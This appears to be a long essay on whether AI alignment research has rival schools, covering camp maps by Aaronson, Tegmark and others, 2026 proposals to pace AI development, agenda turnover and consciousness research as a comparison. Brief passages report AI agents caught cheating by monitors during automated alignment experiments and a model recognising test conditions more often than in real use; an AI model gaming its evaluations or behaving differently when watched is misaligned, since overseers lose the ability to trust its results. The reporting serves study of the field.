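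Aaronson listed eight differences between the Orthodox and Reform camps. In his account, the Orthodox think a few elite engineers will decide humanity's fate, see little value in explaining the problem to the public, worry almost entirely about an AI that deceives people, and have little interest in research on existing models. They also fear that an AI could turn from harmless to murderous within hours or days, talk about one drastic act that would stop anyone from building a misaligned AI, reject the norms of mainstream science, and believe that intelligence alone would be enough to take over the world. Reform researchers differ on every point. For example, they worry at least as much about people who use AI as a weapon, and they expect a slow disaster that well-informed people see coming but can't agree to prevent.

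Daniel Kokotajlo answered him from the Orthodox side. He accepted the first four contrasts as basically right, if a bit lopsided, and called the last four unfair. He pointed out that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of a period more like six months than a few hours. He added that the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join in but don't expect it to change fast enough.

Another commenter objected that the eight points don't match the real clusters, since many people who don't expect doom are also wary of public campaigning. A third scored himself as Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. One reader is too small a sample to generalize from, but if most people in the field got similar scores, the eight opinions would not cluster into two schools.

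Six months later, in a set of slides also titled *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) moved Reform from a branch of alignment to a third position between AI ethics and AI alignment. In AI ethics the worry is an unjust society run with AI, and in AI alignment it is a machine that destroys everyone. Reform's motto was to start wherever you can make progress, whatever the worry. A position between two fields is the kind of opening Collins describes, but one that moved this far in six months is not yet very well defined.

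### Camps, scenes and tribes

In 2025, Max Tegmark divided people into a first camp that wants to win the race to superintelligence safely and a second that wants no race. His division is about what to do, whereas Aaronson's eight points are mostly about what AI will be like and how to do research on it.

aog, in *aog's shortform*, a post on LessWrong, looks instead for "intellectual scenes". A scene has a set of ideas that support one another, a few key thinkers, and a larger group who develop the ideas and act on them. Its members can explore their assumptions without defending them to outsiders every time. The two most influential scenes on this map are:

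- MIRI, LessWrong, Conjecture, Control AI and Pause AI, which expect disaster and want to pause or stop AI development
- Constellation, Redwood Research, the evaluator METR and Anthropic, which work on practical safety techniques and try to make the best of the current course together with AI companies

Another scene is Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. aog associates it with long timelines, optimism about alignment, and worries about too much regulation. It is not among Ngo's clusters.

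The replies show how easily the number of camps changes. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety researchers resembled the Constellation group at least as much as Anthropic's did. Another called DeepMind, Constellation and Anthropic three separate clusters. The first answered that the difference between DeepMind and Constellation was probably smaller than the differences within each group. The second agreed that this was reasonable, because one can describe the clusters at many levels of detail. Both knew the people involved but had no way to settle whether there were two clusters or three.

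Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, which began as a talk for journalists, covers the widest range of camps. To count as a tribe, a group's members must see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs about it, feel some camaraderie, and have common infrastructure such as events, funders or online forums. By this standard Justen counts AI safety as one tribe, though he stresses the vast disagreement inside it. The others include the ethics and bias camp, the "Tech Right" around Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, and the populist base of the American right.

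Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, has been influential, but Justen doesn't count its supporters as a tribe because nobody was holding conferences or spending millions to build a community around it. Justen also excludes academic computer scientists, who lack a shared, passionate ideology, and "Beat China," a slogan that opposing tribes use to promote opposite policies. These criteria filter out opinions and professions, but they don't require a tribe to have successors or beliefs that contradict anyone else's.

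None of these people was a neutral observer. Ngo worked at OpenAI for part of this period, as he disclosed when commenting on the debate about pausing AI. Aaronson joined the side he named. Tegmark was collecting signatures for a statement against racing. Justen discloses that his employer gets money from Coefficient Giving, which his guide describes as a major player.

### Does naming a camp help to create it?

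A critic of Aaronson's labels argued in *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* that they were useful only for "enforcing further division and tribal warfare". Tegmark faced the same objection three years later. The worry is that people who have to declare a side will defend it as part of their identity and find it harder to change their minds.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes how this could happen. Its author, who is pessimistic about alignment, replaces Tegmark's camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence later, safely. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. Many people working on Plan 2 sincerely want to help humanity, but they share workplaces and social circles with others who mainly want status and have convinced themselves that they must build superintelligence first.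 Asking both groups which side they are on pushes them together, although the sincere people have good reasons to support Plan 1 too.

The two plans are also compatible. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* estimates that Plan 2 receives far more money, so a donor who thinks Plan 2 is more likely to succeed might still do more good by giving to Plan 1. One commenter was already pursuing both, pushing for as much coordination as possible while hoping for faster technical progress.

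Tegmark's defenders replied that the strategies are incompatible, and that calling them mere differences of opinion hides a conflict. People from both camps had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In the defenders' view, this alliance hid that some signatories were building what others wanted to prevent. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* added that there is a direct trade-off, because people who care about alignment and aren't trying to stop the race have a reason to get ahead in it.

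Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different decisions. A funder can pay for both treaty work and safety research, but a company has to choose whether to train its next model. Plan 2 is also broader than Tegmark's first camp, since a person can prepare for a race without wanting one. The charge that labels create groups is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether opinions in AI safety moved closer together within each camp after Tegmark named them.

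### Five tests of a school

The maps differ partly because their authors require different things of a group. Five tests come closer to what Collins and Tiryakian mean by a school:

1. The group has a premise that its rivals reject, and not just a different emphasis.
2. It names its opponents and argues against them.
3. It recruits successors who carry on the position.
4. It has its own money and meeting places.
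5. If it is right, most of its rivals' work fails.

The last test is stricter than Collins's law requires, but it helps separate schools from specialties, because a researcher who studies misuse and one who studies AI takeover can both be right. The table applies the tests to Ngo's clusters and, for contrast, to sparse coding, the method of splitting a neural network's activity into recognizable concepts. "Unknown" means the evidence is missing and does not count as a failure.

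| Group | Rejected premise | Named opponents | Successors | Own money and meeting places | Rivals' work fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Structural risk | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |
| Constellation | Against MIRI only | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Prosaic | Against MIRI only | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Partly |
| Mainstream | Against MIRI only | Yes | Unknown | Shared with other fields | No |
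| Sparse coding | No | No | Partly | No | No |

Of these camps, the MIRI cluster best meets the tests for a school. Yudkowsky and Soares openly argue against the companies that we learn too little about AI that could kill people from success with AI too weak to do so. If they are right, most work on today's models will not protect anyone from a superintelligence. The cluster has its own institute, but much of the argument takes place on LessWrong, which is also open to its opponents.

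They are weakest at producing successors. The campaign groups that aog places beside MIRI have adopted its conclusion that companies should stop, but that is different from continuing its research. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* says that useful progress on alignment currently takes a special kind of genius, and finds fault even with attempts by researchers who qualify. If most of the cluster agrees, training a second generation will be hard.

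Constellation, prosaic and mainstream researchers all seem to accept that people can learn enough from current models to make later ones safer, which MIRI denies. They disagree about how much speculation is useful and which threats matter most, but a person could move from one cluster to another without giving up that premise. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* similarly complains that the approaches of Redwood, Anthropic and other newer organizations, though all different from MIRI's, resemble one another and tend to be the sort that would interest Paul Christiano.

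These three clusters look more like one broad position than three schools. The prosaic cluster gets "partly" in the last column because, if its members' doubts about theory are right, much of MIRI's earlier research was a waste of time. But those doubts wouldn't refute MIRI's case for stopping. Mainstream researchers make an even weaker claim against their rivals, since under Aaronson's motto people can work on whatever worries them.

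The mainstream cluster has its own meeting places in universities, journals and conferences, but shares them with thousands of people who have no interest in alignment. A commenter on *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment* saw a "camp-ish divide" between academics and LessWrong, with neither community taking the time to read the other's work. This suggests the two are separate specialties rather than rival schools.

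Structural risk is the hardest cluster to judge. Its members could argue that many well-behaved AIs may still cause a catastrophe together, so aligning each one separately would not be enough. That would limit what rival work can achieve without making it useless. Hendrycks runs an organization and Krueger is an academic, so both could train successors, but that alone doesn't show that anyone is continuing a common position.

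Epoch might qualify as a school better than some of Ngo's clusters do. Its optimism about alignment contradicts MIRI's pessimism, and aog says its ideas also motivate Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. One commenter noted that the ideas mostly came from the MIRI and LessWrong cluster and that Epoch combined them in a new way, which is how new positions often begin in Collins's history. But another commenter doubted that Epoch had ever been a safety organization, so Epoch could be a rival from outside alignment.

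Sparse coding fails nearly every test for a school. It has critics, but no group exists to oppose it, and newcomers who learn the method can later drop it. A team at Google DeepMind largely did so after poor results, without anyone having to change their mind about whether humanity would survive.

### Where the central members went

If the clusters were durable, they should have survived their members' job changes. The moves of eight of the thirteen people Ngo named give some idea of whether the clusters did.

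Yudkowsky and Soares were still at MIRI when their book came out in 2025, though the institute had changed its mission the year before. Christiano became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Leike for Anthropic and Sutskever to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Amodei still runs Anthropic. Aaronson was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, visiting OpenAI for a year, when AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed him that April.

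Karnofsky made the clearest move between clusters. He had co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and according to Justen he joined Anthropic in January 2025. The two organisations already had close ties. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was a major early investor in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy programme lead sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Ngo has since described Anthropic as the cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism, the movement that Open Philanthropy developed alongside. He finds it very plausible that the rest of the movement will mainly supply Anthropic with recruits.

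So the boundary between the Constellation and prosaic clusters has probably weakened. People can change employers without changing their views, and Karnofsky may have kept his old premises. But if recruits from one cluster's network go on to work for the other's company, the two clusters will struggle to train separate successors.

None of the eight moved between MIRI and its opponents. That is weak evidence, because the eight include only two people on MIRI's side and leave out Hendrycks, Krueger, Critch, Shlegeris and Bau. The history of the quarrel is better evidence. Karnofsky published a sharp criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official grant area in 2016 and went on to spend more than $530 million on it. Yet more than a decade after Karnofsky's criticism, Justen still found resentment and persistent online attacks between the two networks,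 which agreed that the danger was real but still argued about what to do.

Constellation and the prosaic cluster have grown closer during a boom, when Collins expects schools to split. A merger of rival schools would be evidence against his theory, but these two don't appear to have had contradictory premises. Seven senior OpenAI employees did leave to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. But that dispute was about trust, and it produced a new organization, not a new school.

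The opponents also share a past, as Carnap and Heidegger did. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, to come as soon as possible. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment. People can evidently leave a position, even one they later become best known for opposing.

### The argument over pace in 2026

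Tegmark observed that his first camp tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while his second wanted binding safety standards like those for medicines. Events in 2026 tested his division.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter supports Tegmark's earlier claim that company money does not simply determine a person's camp. He had mentioned an employee who would have signed the 2025 statement but feared the professional consequences. The letter doesn't show which camp its signatories belong to, because people who want a ban and people who want a safer race could both ask for a way to slow down.

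Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

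Amodei now belongs in the second camp by Tegmark's test of policy, because he wants binding rules, but he remains in the first by the test of conduct, because Anthropic is still building more capable models. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days.

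OpenAI's leaders went further in what they said. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the first camp's belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

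It also sounds rather like a 2025 statement that the heads of the leading American companies declined to sign. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, as well as strong public support. OpenAI's proposal would instead let development continue up to a limit that the companies have agreed and can later raise.

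Company leaders who back slowing down therefore no longer fit Tegmark's first camp very well, but they haven't joined the second. They want to build superintelligence, but slowly and only while the safeguards keep up, a position he had no name for. Tegmark may have described 2025 accurately, but his division into two fixed groups didn't last, because people in one group could accept part of the other's programme without leaving their jobs.

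A sceptic could reply that the leaders have changed only their language. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* would raise the question of who is sincere, and a six-week delay doesn't settle it. If the companies keep to a limit when that means losing a lead over a competitor, that would be much stronger evidence of a new position.

Justen's map fit these events better than Tegmark's. Justen had reported the Tech Right's suspicion that established companies such as Anthropic use talk of safety to get regulations that protect them from competitors. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". But that dispute is between alignment's largest employers and people outside the field, so it doesn't add to the number of schools within it.

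### Disputes over strategy and disputes over premises

The 2026 proposals changed what company leaders say should happen, but those leaders still disagree with MIRI about the same premise. A 90-day wait is useful only if people can learn something in that time that makes the next model safer. OpenAI's limits depend on someone being able to tell whether safeguards that work at one level will be adequate at the next. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such lessons carry over well enough, so they could welcome the delay and still reject the reason for it.

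The companies also disagree with each other about how to measure progress. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. The two sides share a premise, and experiments could settle much of their disagreement.

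Some researchers argue about premises rather than strategy. *Foom & Doom 2* claims that future AI will be of a different type from today's, and that without a conceptual breakthrough it will pursue its goals with complete indifference to human life. It calls researchers who focus on large language models bizarrely optimistic for putting the chance of doom at 50% or less. Someone who accepts this argument could campaign for a ban or spend the next ten years looking for the breakthrough.

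People can also want the same policy for different reasons. According to Tegmark, members of his second camp oppose racing because they fear that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, cause extinction, leave people powerless or bring about something like Orwell's *1984*. Only some of these fears depend on alignment being hard, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be ideal for a dictator. Someone who worries mainly about dictatorship could think MIRI is wrong about the technical problem and still sign the same statement.

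A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* separated technical disputes from strategic ones. The technical questions included whether an AI becomes harder to correct as it grows more capable, how likely a sudden jump in ability is, and whether an AI might be just kind enough to leave people alone. The strategic questions included whether a long pause would become unstable, and whether governments would accept one before they had seen something frightening. In this commenter's experience, some people understand every step of the argument that alignment is hard and still don't find it convincing. Better explanations alone probably won't remove that disagreement, so it is a more promising basis for a lasting school than a vote on this year's legislation.

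*Plan 1 and Plan 2* is by a researcher who spent most of three and a half years on alignment research outside the prosaic approach, then decided that too little time was left and began moving to work on stopping the race. An agenda survey would have recorded a departure from research, and a list of policy camps might have recorded a new member, but the researcher had been pessimistic about alignment all along.

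## How research directions begin, merge and fade

The researcher who left alignment research to work on stopping the AI race made the same change that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made in 2024. We need a history with dates to tell whether moves like these leave fewer groups or just different ones, because a list of camps or agendas from a single year can't show that.

A public dataset lists 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, such as foundings, publications, grants and changes of mission. Its compiler sorted them by actor (129) and research direction (18). A direction is usually broader than an agenda. For example, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is one direction in the dataset, but the 2025 Shallow Review split such work into 14 agendas.

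### What an event count can show

The compiler warns that the number of events recorded reflects how much was collected, not how much happened. Coverage of recent years draws on several passes through original documents, while coverage of the early years relies more on retrospectives. The research milestones for 2024 and 2025 came from the Shallow Review, so agreement between the two sources about those years is not independent confirmation.

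The main trend in the dataset is a move from philosophy to experiments. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% from 2024 onwards. Leaving out grants, those percentages represent about six of nine events in the first period and about five of 82 in the last. The last period is also much shorter, so recorded foundational events became more frequent. That doesn't prove foundational work grew, because the compiler searched the last period more thoroughly.

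Preprint counts are a useful check. One search, which counted each safety paper only once, found 351 from 2021 and 3,813 from 2025. Searches for individual research directions are less reliable, because broad phrases catch unrelated papers and one paper can match several directions, but they are still good enough to detect very large changes.

### Human feedback became ordinary engineering

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues taught AI systems what people wanted by asking people to compare examples of the systems' behaviour. Companies now use a version of this on language models. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the main model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. A later method skips the second model and trains the main model on people's choices.

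Searches for these techniques find 25 preprints from 2021, 43 from 2022, 275 from 2023, 1,010 from 2024 and 1,777 from 2025. The annual count grew 71-fold in four years, while safety preprints as a whole increased about 11-fold. Yet the dataset's last event under the direction's original name, reward modelling, dates from 2017, so someone who relied on the event count would think the direction had ended just before its greatest success.

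The method spread because companies needed models that follow instructions, and many of the people who now publish on it probably don't think of it as safety research. The 2025 Shallow Review has no separate entry for it. The nearest entry, on alignment after initial training, has 16 outputs, about one for every 110 of that year's preprints.

An agenda can leave the list because it succeeded, as learning from human feedback did. Researchers built on the result, much as Collins describes in the natural sciences, and no rival defeated the agenda or took its recruits. Its success settled a question about technique but not the dispute over premises. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that human feedback makes today's models more helpful and still deny that it would work on a superintelligence.

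### Agent foundations lost its institute

MIRI says it focused on building communities from about 2006 to 2012 and turned to the mathematics of agent foundations in 2013. It prioritized a new set of engineering-heavy projects from 2017 to 2020.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Its leaders thought the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI added that it had become relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI work for a very long time.

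MIRI (2024) reported that its agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. It said senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided to part ways.

A commenter on the MIRI newsletter asked why an organization that wants a pause would not fund the research that a pause is supposed to make time for. Someone at the institute replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though they themselves thought the research did more good than harm. Another commenter saw an advantage in the split, since the theorists could now seek money from people who disliked the institute's politics. But a network set up for several former members got only a little funding, and most of them still had to apply for grants separately.

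Work on agent foundations continued after MIRI changed its mission. Arb Research lists ten outputs under agent foundations for 2025, plus 20 under three closely related agendas (tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda). Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people in March 2026, the third in a series. On LessWrong, Dellago lists the launch of AIXI Labs, an organization that studies an idealized mathematical model of an intelligent agent. The dataset runs to June 2026 but has no agent foundations event after MIRI's change of mission, so it makes the direction look less active than it was.

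MIRI dropped an agenda but kept its premise, and the theorists continued the agenda without the institute. MIRI is now a slightly weaker candidate for a school, because its students have no obvious place to continue its research. The conference could train a new generation, but people can attend it without sharing MIRI's pessimism.

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured, and disbanded it in May 2024 after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned. Fortune (2024) names eight more people who left the company, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Collin Burns. The 2024 Shallow Review still listed the team's agenda, and a reader objected that the team no longer existed. One of the compilers replied that work on the agenda continued elsewhere, even though its main team was gone. The 2025 edition supports this, listing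 four outputs on weak-to-strong generalization, the team's idea of using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

### Interpretability grew and divided

Modern work on reverse-engineering neural networks took shape in 2020 with the first Circuits papers. Searches for this and related interpretability methods find 69 preprints from 2021, 81 from 2022, 125 from 2023, 257 from 2024 and 657 from 2025. The increase is about 9.5-fold, slightly less than for safety research as a whole, so interpretability did not clearly crowd out other work.

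Several small organizations now specialize in interpretability, among them Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Tilde, Simplex and Decode Research. The dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and its compiler calculates that the field received 37 times as much scientific attention as those grants would predict. But that calculation excludes Goodfire's $50 million from investors and everything Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend on their own teams, so it is better evidence of who pays for interpretability than evidence that the field is neglected.

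Researchers also disagree about the aim of interpretability. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, supporters of pragmatic interpretability would rather detect hidden goals now than try to reverse engineer a model completely. Collins expects a growing position to split, and this disagreement could be an early sign of that. The two groups probably aren't separate schools yet, because simple detectors would still be useful if researchers had a full account of how a model works, and they can help the researchers who want one.

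Interpretability may eventually follow human feedback into ordinary engineering. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text, and its researchers used it to audit a model before release. The model showed awareness of being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1% of real use. If companies run such audits on every model, a future survey may list them as routine testing.

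### Three editions of the Shallow Review

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its compilers explain the last increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown."

The compilers think the field grows by about 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to 360. The count of safety preprints rose by 74% between 2024 and 2025, which would have taken 300 links to about 520. On either figure, more than half of the extra 500 links came from harder searching or broader categories. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry in 2025, up from one hour in 2024, and added a systematic search of preprints. In 2023, an agenda needed only to be known to the compilers and to have at least one person recently working on it.

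The headings changed too, often without any change in the research:

| 2024 heading | 2025 heading | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Various capability and safety evaluations | Eleven entries, such as autonomy, sandbagging and self-replication | Split |
| Timaeus: Developmental interpretability | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | Organization's name dropped |
| Social-instinct AGI | Brainlike-AGI Safety | Renamed and moved |
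| Eliciting model anomalies | Model psychopathology | Renamed and moved |
| Cyborgism | None | Dropped as a heading |

Moving away from what the compilers call "charisma-based" agendas can shorten a list even when no agendas have merged, because two laboratories that use the same method no longer need separate entries. It can also hide people who are still active. Andrew Saxe's laboratory had its own heading in 2024 but not in 2025, although Dellago's page also lists the launch of Principia, a new agenda that Saxe leads.

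Agendas with no public output during the year go to the bottom of the list, and those known to be inactive go to a "graveyard". The compilers checked most of these cases with the people involved, which is sensible because work can continue without public output. The 2024 edition initially omitted social-instinct AGI, but the compilers restored the entry after the researcher responsible pointed out that the work was continuing. Otherwise, the agenda would have seemed to end in 2024 and restart in 2025.

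Real turnover is still high. One of the compilers wrote in 2023 that the active agendas had changed completely in five years. Even if that is an exaggeration, many agendas last only a small fraction of a generation as Collins defines it.

### Agendas, organizations, money and schools

Research agendas in AI alignment don't appear to be consolidating. The list of them got longer, though mostly because its compilers searched harder and divided evaluations into finer categories. Some agendas also became part of ordinary engineering, so the number of separate lines of work probably rose much less than the number of links.

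The dataset records 24 new organizations in 2024, more than in any other year, then seven in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. The zero is more likely due to incomplete data than to a sudden end to foundings, and incomplete data may also explain some of the drop in 2025. Closures are even harder to count because small groups that stop working rarely announce it. The dataset has only three in more than twenty years: the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024.

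Counting new organizations ignores their size, and many of the 24 new ones have between one and five people. If all 24 had five, they would employ 120 people, less than a quarter of the 500 or more who, by Arb's estimate, work on iterative alignment, mostly at large companies. The number of organizations can therefore rise while most of the work stays in a few of them. The large companies also control access to their strongest unreleased models, and founding more small organizations cannot make up for that access.

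Grant money became less concentrated. Of about $128 million in recorded grants from 2014 to 2019, at least $90 million came from Open Philanthropy in three grants, so the effective number of funders was at most about two. Over the whole period from 2014 to 2026 it was 6.7, largely because Britain, Canada and other governments began to pay for safety research. Some of the government figures are budgets rather than money already spent. The dataset also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff, so total spending could have become more concentrated even as grants spread out. If companies employed 500 safety staff at an average cost of $200,000 a year each, they would spend $100 million a year, not far below the recent annual total of grants.

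Schools changed least, and none of the events described here merged MIRI's position with that of its opponents. The new interpretability companies are a poor test of Collins's rule that strong positions split, because a new company can share all its premises with older companies. The closer ties between the Constellation and prosaic clusters may reduce the number of camps, though probably not the number of schools.

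### Automated researchers

OpenAI's superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents could do a narrow version of this job. Kirchner, who was on Fortune's list of departures, now works at Anthropic, so work on this agenda also continued after its original team ended.

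The agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattering users. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tested each one on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the results, and the agents could see one another's scores and code before proposing the next method. They proposed 1,601 methods in total. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the attempts, none of which became a reported result.

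Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing for training, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

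Most of the 1,601 methods used one of a few basic approaches. Across all ten failures, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, 28% on preference optimization, a descendant of the human-feedback work of 2017, and 14% on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The effective number of training methods is only about 2.4. For some failures the methods varied even less, with 98% using the same basic approach on flattery and 95% using preference optimization on power seeking. The agents proposed more novel methods when the team rejected familiar ones, but the novel methods did not always work better.

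*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that AI agents that share training data and weights may make the same mistakes, so ten papers that seem to confirm one another could all depend on one false assumption. The paper adds that a large volume of results puts pressure on human reviewers, and that people are poor judges of whether a body of research is broad enough.

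Nobody has yet measured how these agents affect the whole field, so their effect on the number of agendas is a matter of inference. Cheap agents could let one person maintain a line of work that used to need a team, and future surveys might list hundreds of tiny agendas. Or the agents might keep converging on familiar methods and add thousands of papers to existing agendas. The effective number of agendas would rise in the first case and stay flat or fall in the second, so later editions of the Shallow Review could help show which is happening.

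There is less reason to expect more schools. At the two hours Arb spent on each entry, one person would need 80 working weeks to read 1,601 short papers. Nobody had to read them all in this experiment because the best could be found by score, but that works only when people agree on what to score. MIRI and its opponents have not agreed on a test of whether a method will work on a superintelligence. Each side could use agents to produce more results, but people would still have limited time to follow the argument.

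AI systems that read and summarize research could loosen that limit, or give everyone the same summary and make opinions more alike. A lone theorist without students could use agents to keep producing work on a position. By Collins's test, the position would become a school only if other people took it up and carried it on.

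## Two other fields with long lists and few schools

Consciousness research and psychotherapy have longer lists than alignment, and in both fields a handful of positions get most of the attention. Both fields are also older, so they give some idea of whether long lists eventually shrink, whether rival schools merge, and whether a well-designed experiment can rule out a school.

### Hundreds of theories of consciousness

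A theory of consciousness tries to explain why tasting coffee or being in pain feels like something, and how these experiences relate to the brain. Robert Lawrence Kuhn, who has a doctorate in neurophysiology and hosts the television series *Closer To Truth*, has collected these theories for years. The outline in his *A Landscape of Consciousness* (2024) has 209 numbered entries in ten categories. Materialism has 97 entries, in ten subgroups. The other categories are non-reductive physicalism, quantum theories, integrated information theory, panpsychism (the view that mind is present throughout nature), monism, dualism, idealism, anomalous and altered states, and theories that challenge the attempt to explain consciousness.

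In an essay also called *A Landscape of Consciousness*, Kuhn says the purpose was to "collect and categorize, not assess and adjudicate", and admits that several entries are not complete theories. A reviewer for the journal recommended dropping the purely philosophical and religious entries. Kuhn refused, and the journal printed them all. Dualism, idealism and anomalous states alone have 56 entries, so accepting the recommendation could have shortened the list by a quarter or more.

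The list has since grown to 350 theories in *What 350 different theories of consciousness reveal about reality* (Kuhn, October 2025) and to about 500, in 11 categories, in *Landscape of Consciousness* on the website Closer To Truth. Many of the original entries are decades or centuries old, so most of the growth probably comes from cataloguing more existing work, as it did in the surveys of alignment agendas.

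Kuhn's categories don't match the main rivalries either. Integrated information theory has its own category, while two of its best-known competitors share a subgroup of materialism with twelve other entries.

### Four theories with most of the experiments

Yaron and colleagues (2022), in *The ConTraSt database for analysing and comparing empirical studies of consciousness theories*, collected 412 experiments whose authors had interpreted the results in light of at least one of four leading theories:

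- global workspace theory (224 experiments): information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely
- recurrent processing theory (140): consciousness comes from feedback loops between brain areas, such as those that handle vision
- integrated information theory (101): consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole
- higher-order theories (12): a mental state is conscious when the brain also represents itself as being in that state

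Some experiments concerned more than one theory. The team chose the four theories before it searched, so the database can't show that the field has exactly four schools. But it does show how differently the schools work. A program given only an experiment's methods could predict with 80% accuracy which theories the experiment would support, compared with 68% for guesses based on how often each theory received support.

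Bias is one explanation. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory, and only 7% tested predictions from more than one. Another explanation is that the theorists study different things. Of the experiments that supported integrated information theory, 79% compared states, such as being awake and being under anaesthetic. Of those that supported global workspace theory, 73% studied content, meaning what a person is conscious of at a given moment. Among experiments on states alone, the program did no better than chance, and among those on content it did only slightly better. Much of its success therefore came from the difference between experiments on states and experiments on content.

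Mudrik et al. (2025) suggest that researchers should first establish which phenomenon each theory explains, because a search for one unified theory will probably fail if the phenomena differ. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* also considers convergence unlikely, since theorists disagree about what consciousness is. Some of the four schools may therefore be closer to specialties that use the same word for different phenomena. This would also help explain why support for all four grew in parallel, with no sign that one theory drew supporters away from another.

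### A joint test of two rivals

The Cogitate Consortium tried to test two of these schools against each other. Before anyone saw the data, supporters of global workspace theory and of integrated information theory agreed with neutral researchers on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data without the supporters.

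*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It recorded brain activity with scanners in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes inside the brain in 34 patients with epilepsy. The theories differ mainly about the role of the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead.

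| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the image? | Mostly at the back of the brain | In the prefrontal cortex too | Type of image in both places, but its orientation clearly only at the back |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The prefrontal cortex responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back, and a prefrontal response only at the start |
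| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither, though an exploratory one found some brief prefrontal links |

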